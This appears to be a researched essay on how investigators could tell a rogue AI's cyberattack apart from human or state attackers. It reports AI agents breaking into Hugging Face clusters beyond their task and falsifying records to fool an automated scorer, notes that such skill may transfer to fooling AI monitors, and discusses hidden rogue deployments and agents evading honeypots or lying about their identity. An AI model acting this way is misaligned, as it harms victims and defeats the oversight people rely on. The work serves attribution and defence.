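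For breaking into computers, the ability to do harm seems to have come before the ability to hide it. The July agents gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's clusters but left a detailed account of how they did it. METR found that agents are strongest at tasks where success is easy to check, which suggests a reason. It is easy to check whether a break-in worked, so a model can practise break-ins many times in training. Deception is harder to learn this way because an agent that misleads a person seldom finds out whether the person believed it.

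Deceiving an automated scorer is different, because the score shows whether it worked. The July agents concentrated on this kind of deception. This is more worrying because people no longer do most of the monitoring. Laboratories now have other AI models read agents' work first, and an agent that has learned to fool a scorer may already have much of what it needs to fool these monitors.

Whether an AI can do harm before it can hide also depends on the kind of harm. Deleting a company's files takes minutes, so an agent with no skill at concealment could do it before being caught. A rogue deployment would need to stay hidden for weeks or months before it could do the damage that Cotra describes. An AI able to do that kind of harm would therefore also be able to hide, so any useful warning would have to come from earlier attempts that failed.

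## Telling a rogue AI from human attackers and rival states

A rogue AI with no skill at hiding could still go unidentified if investigators mistook its work for a criminal's or a foreign government's. The mistake is easy to make now that people attack computers with the same models that have gone rogue.

### How investigators name an attacker

Attribution can mean finding the machine an attack came from, the person who launched it, or the party ultimately responsible, as Lin explains in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. In an ordinary state operation, investigators may trace a server to a hacker, and the hacker to a government. When a person directs an AI agent, the agent does the hacker's work, but a person still ordered the attack. With a rogue AI, investigators might trace the attack to a server, an agent and the company running the agent, but find no person who gave the order.

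Investigators combine several kinds of clue. Attackers often reuse servers, internet addresses and pieces of code, so a new attack may resemble an old one. The target suggests who stood to gain, and the hours of activity may match a working day in a particular time zone. Governments can also draw on intercepted messages and informants. Investigators have no standard method for weighing these clues and no common scale for expressing confidence in the result.

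Skill used to be a clue as well, because only a well-funded team could run a complicated attack on many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, concludes that skill is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. One hacktivist with stolen access keys sustained a campaign that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop notes that in another case Chinese undergraduates ran an "exploit foundry", an operation that produces tools for breaking into software.

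Code is also becoming a weaker clue. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated had AI agents rebuild its malicious software whenever security products began to detect it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents to vary their behaviour so much that recognisable patterns will be hard to establish and will not last. They also expect attackers to divide the work among several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole attack. And a criminal's agent and a rogue one may write similar code if they run on the same model.

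An attacker's choice of targets has been a more reliable clue to its identity. Anthropic's findings about the Russian group fit public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. The group pursued Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones, and one of its operators spoke Russian. Anthropic was well placed to learn the operator's language because the operator was giving instructions to Claude, but a victim would have seen only Claude's actions.

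An odd choice of target can be good evidence of a rogue AI, as it might have been at Hugging Face, where the agents opened datasets connected with a hacking test. But the target will look odd only if the agent's task is odd. An agent researching drone components for a legitimate customer could go too far and break into the same companies that a Russian spy would.

Working hours may still help distinguish a rogue AI from an attack run by people. An agent can work all night, but a person who has to approve its next step can't, so regular pauses would suggest that somebody is in charge.

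### A person behind the agent

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign in which people left most of an attack to an AI agent. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and investigated over the next ten days. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

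The instructions people gave in those few minutes made this a human operation rather than a rogue one. The instructions probably left no trace on the victims' machines, but Anthropic could see them.

Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but not how long the campaign had been running by then. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group (with high confidence, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues) but did not publish the evidence. The tools would have been little help in identifying the group, because the operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software that anyone can download. Outsiders have good reason to accept that people were directing Claude, but much less evidence about who those people were.

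When Hugging Face recognised an AI agent in its systems the following July, it assumed an attacker had sent the agent. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that people associate cyberattacks with states and hacker groups, and that "we don't think about a company like OpenAI" (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

Since then, the assumption has become more reasonable. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools. Many of the tools were designed for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that some are now free to download, and that the attacks have led to intrusions and disrupted organisations' work. Attackers combine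 the tools with cheap open models, or buy access to models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported.

Official forecasts also attribute AI-powered attacks to people, or at least to governments. In its annual report, summarised in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. It received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant. The agencies are probably right that people are behind nearly all the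 AI-driven attacks they see. But a rogue agent that guessed weak passwords, as attackers' AI tools do, could be counted in the same statistics without anybody knowing.

As more people use AI agents to carry out intrusions, evidence of AI involvement becomes less useful for finding rogue AIs. If there are 10 intrusions by rogue AIs in a year and 90 by people directing agents, an investigator who proves that an AI carried out one of them has a one-in-ten chance of having found a rogue AI. If human-directed intrusions rise to 990 the next year and rogue ones stay at 10, the chance falls to one in a hundred.

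### Decoys that catch agents

Researchers have tried to count the AI agents among attackers by setting up honeypots, decoy servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to enter. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research made to look like a poorly protected server. It had ten internet addresses in various countries and sensitive-sounding web names, such as one suggesting a defence project.

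Reworr and Volkov sorted the visitors by planting instructions addressed to AI models in the server's login message, its replies to commands and some of its files. Ordinary attack software can't respond to such instructions. A person can, but needs several seconds to read them and type an answer, while Palisade's own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov counted a visitor that followed the instructions as a possible agent, and one that also answered quickly as a confirmed agent.

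In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. One visitor that followed the instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person playing along. The latest count on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, from December 2025, was 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer attackers than detections.

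These figures predate the rise of autumn 2026, and they were probably too low even at the time. The decoy offered only a remote login, so it would have missed attackers interested in any other service. It would also have counted an agent that ignored the planted instructions as ordinary software, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions. An agent that reasoned for ten seconds before answering would have looked like a person.

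In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of decoy, which holds credentials that an attacker would find useful. It releases them only after the visitor has named the model it runs on and written some text, such as a record of a planned change. Agents gave a name in 95% of runs, but in 32% they gave at least one false name. An agent running on Grok 4.6 identified itself 123 times in 69 different ways, and gave its correct name once. If none of the names is believable, a program compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

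The researchers also identified the harness, the software that runs a model's tools, from signs such as how long it waits for a slow reply. They picked the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. When they told six of the models to give false names, the names were no longer useful, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

A victim with such a decoy would know which developer to ask for help, and Hugging Face did not know whose model it was facing. But most of the July activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released. The writing comparison only finds the closest match among the models it already covers, so it would have named the wrong model, though perhaps a related one from OpenAI. The agents might still have volunteered the right name.

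The decoy can't show whether a person sent the agent, because a model is likely to write a change record in much the same style either way. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which one attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

### Solar Sunrise and Olympic Destroyer

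Governments have suspected the wrong country when the attackers were human. In early February 1998, intruders got into unclassified US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. American officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and the targets, and because some of the traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. About three weeks later, the investigation, codenamed Solar Sunrise, led to two teenagers in California. Israeli police arrested their 18-year-old mentor about six weeks after the Air Force first noticed the intrusions.

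The teenagers happened to attack when Iraq had a motive, though they hadn't tried to look Iraqi. A rogue AI could also happen to attack during a future crisis, when a state has a motive.

The attackers behind the Olympic Destroyer malware planted false clues about who they were. On 9 February 2018, it disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, taking down the Wi-Fi and the official website. Researchers found similarities between its code and that of North Korean and Chinese groups. About two weeks later, The Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies who had tried to implicate North Korea. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged the closest match with North Korean code. The US government charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

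Nobody has reported a rogue AI planting evidence against a country. The agents of July 2026 did try to falsify records, but they were trying to mislead an automated scorer.

| Case | Early suspicion | Responsible | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Two teenagers in California and one in Israel | About three weeks to find the Californians, six to arrest the Israeli |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, among others | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks until officials blamed Russia in the press, two years and eight months until charges |
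| Hugging Face, 2026 | An attacker using an AI agent | OpenAI's agents | Nine days from the first access to production systems |

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency, a set of RAND exercises about an unattributed cyberattack, over two months starting in spring 2025. Each of the four sessions lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Everyone in the fourth session was a current or former official, but only one of the 12 people in the third was.

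In the first half, participants heard that other countries were reporting similar attacks. Their options included military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. They considered China, a rogue AI and terrorists as possible attackers. They would have responded to a terrorist attack with a broad coalition, ideally including China.

They favoured isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, whoever the attacker was. They also worried that more attacks might be coming, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action that would itself be disruptive. This suggests that governments may not wait for investigators to finish before they act.

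In the second half, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world. They thought a private channel to Beijing, set up before any such crisis, would help the two governments coordinate their response. They also wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

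RAND concluded that the government needs to be able to attribute such attacks quickly. Participants wanted a way to find out who owned an AI agent and whether it had attacked by accident or on purpose. They noted that most of the expertise is in private companies, so the government might need help from AI laboratories. RAND's other priorities were more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would find missing than of what would work, because nobody tested whether faster attribution would have changed the outcome.

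Other exercises have used different culprits. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where the scenario involved criminals exploiting a fictional government-backed model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later included signs of foreign interference. In a real case, both suspicions could be correct, and investigators who found a foreign spy might stop looking at the AI.

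### Whether governments would wait for the answer

States have often been slow to accuse one another, which leaves time to discover that a suspicion is mistaken. The United States did not bomb Iraq over Solar Sunrise, and nobody is known to have retaliated against North Korea for the attack on the Olympics. Kuehn (2023) observes that governments often choose not to publicly name the state behind a cyberattack or bring a case. In the summer and early autumn of 2016, security companies blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. The US government did so officially only on 7 October, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*.

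However, a government that waits can still be wrong, and outsiders may be unable to check its accusation. The American statement of October 2016 gave no evidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that governments only sometimes mention evidence or state how likely they are to be right when they make official accusations. Eichensehr (2020) proposed a rule of international law that would require states to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check an accusation. At the time, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were blocking the development of such standards.

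The cases in which governments waited were also mild. The outage of the Olympic website, for example, killed nobody. If an attack were killing people and more attacks seemed likely, leaders might have only hours to decide, and the participants in RAND's exercises leaned towards acting.

A developer might find the answer in its logs in that time. OpenAI's responders connected the company's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face about a day after they began investigating the alert of 19 July 2026, but most of the nine days had passed before anyone at OpenAI was looking. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two measures that could speed up the search. Agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry an identifier that others could verify cryptographically, and AI companies, cloud providers and governments would share information about attacks. A power company could then quickly find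 out whose agent had misbehaved, provided the agent was using its own identifier.

Logs are less conclusive when the agent belongs to a customer. In one of the criminal campaigns that Anthropic disrupted in 2026, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would have pointed first to the key's owner. If a rogue AI had stolen the key, the developer would have seen a customer's account giving instructions and would naturally have looked for a person using it.

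Attribution would be harder still if a government lost control of its own military agent. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that rivalry will push states to deploy autonomous cyber weapons before testing them fully, and that states will design many of them to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one. If such a weapon escaped, its code, its targets and any intercepted messages about the project would point to the state that built it. Investigators who correctly identified that state could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had ordered the attack.

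Dubber and Lazar argue that an escaped agent could go undetected despite its size and noise, because intruders have taken hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced organisations without anyone noticing in time. Their argument is fair, but even a victim that found every copy of the agent would not know whether the attack was intentional.

The government that had lost control of its AI could try to prove its innocence by showing the victim its logs, but it might refuse because they would reveal how its weapon worked. The victim might also reject the logs, since a government that had ordered the attack would have a reason to blame a runaway AI. Comparing the logs with the victim's records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared theirs, could confirm what the agent had done, but it couldn't prove that nobody had given an order, because somebody could have given one in person or deleted it from the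 log.

Even a friendly company met some suspicion when it reported its own runaway agents. SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. OpenAI could later let outside researchers in to check it. A government under attack would have to decide much sooner whether to believe a rival's claim that its AI had gone rogue, and would be unlikely to get the access needed to check.
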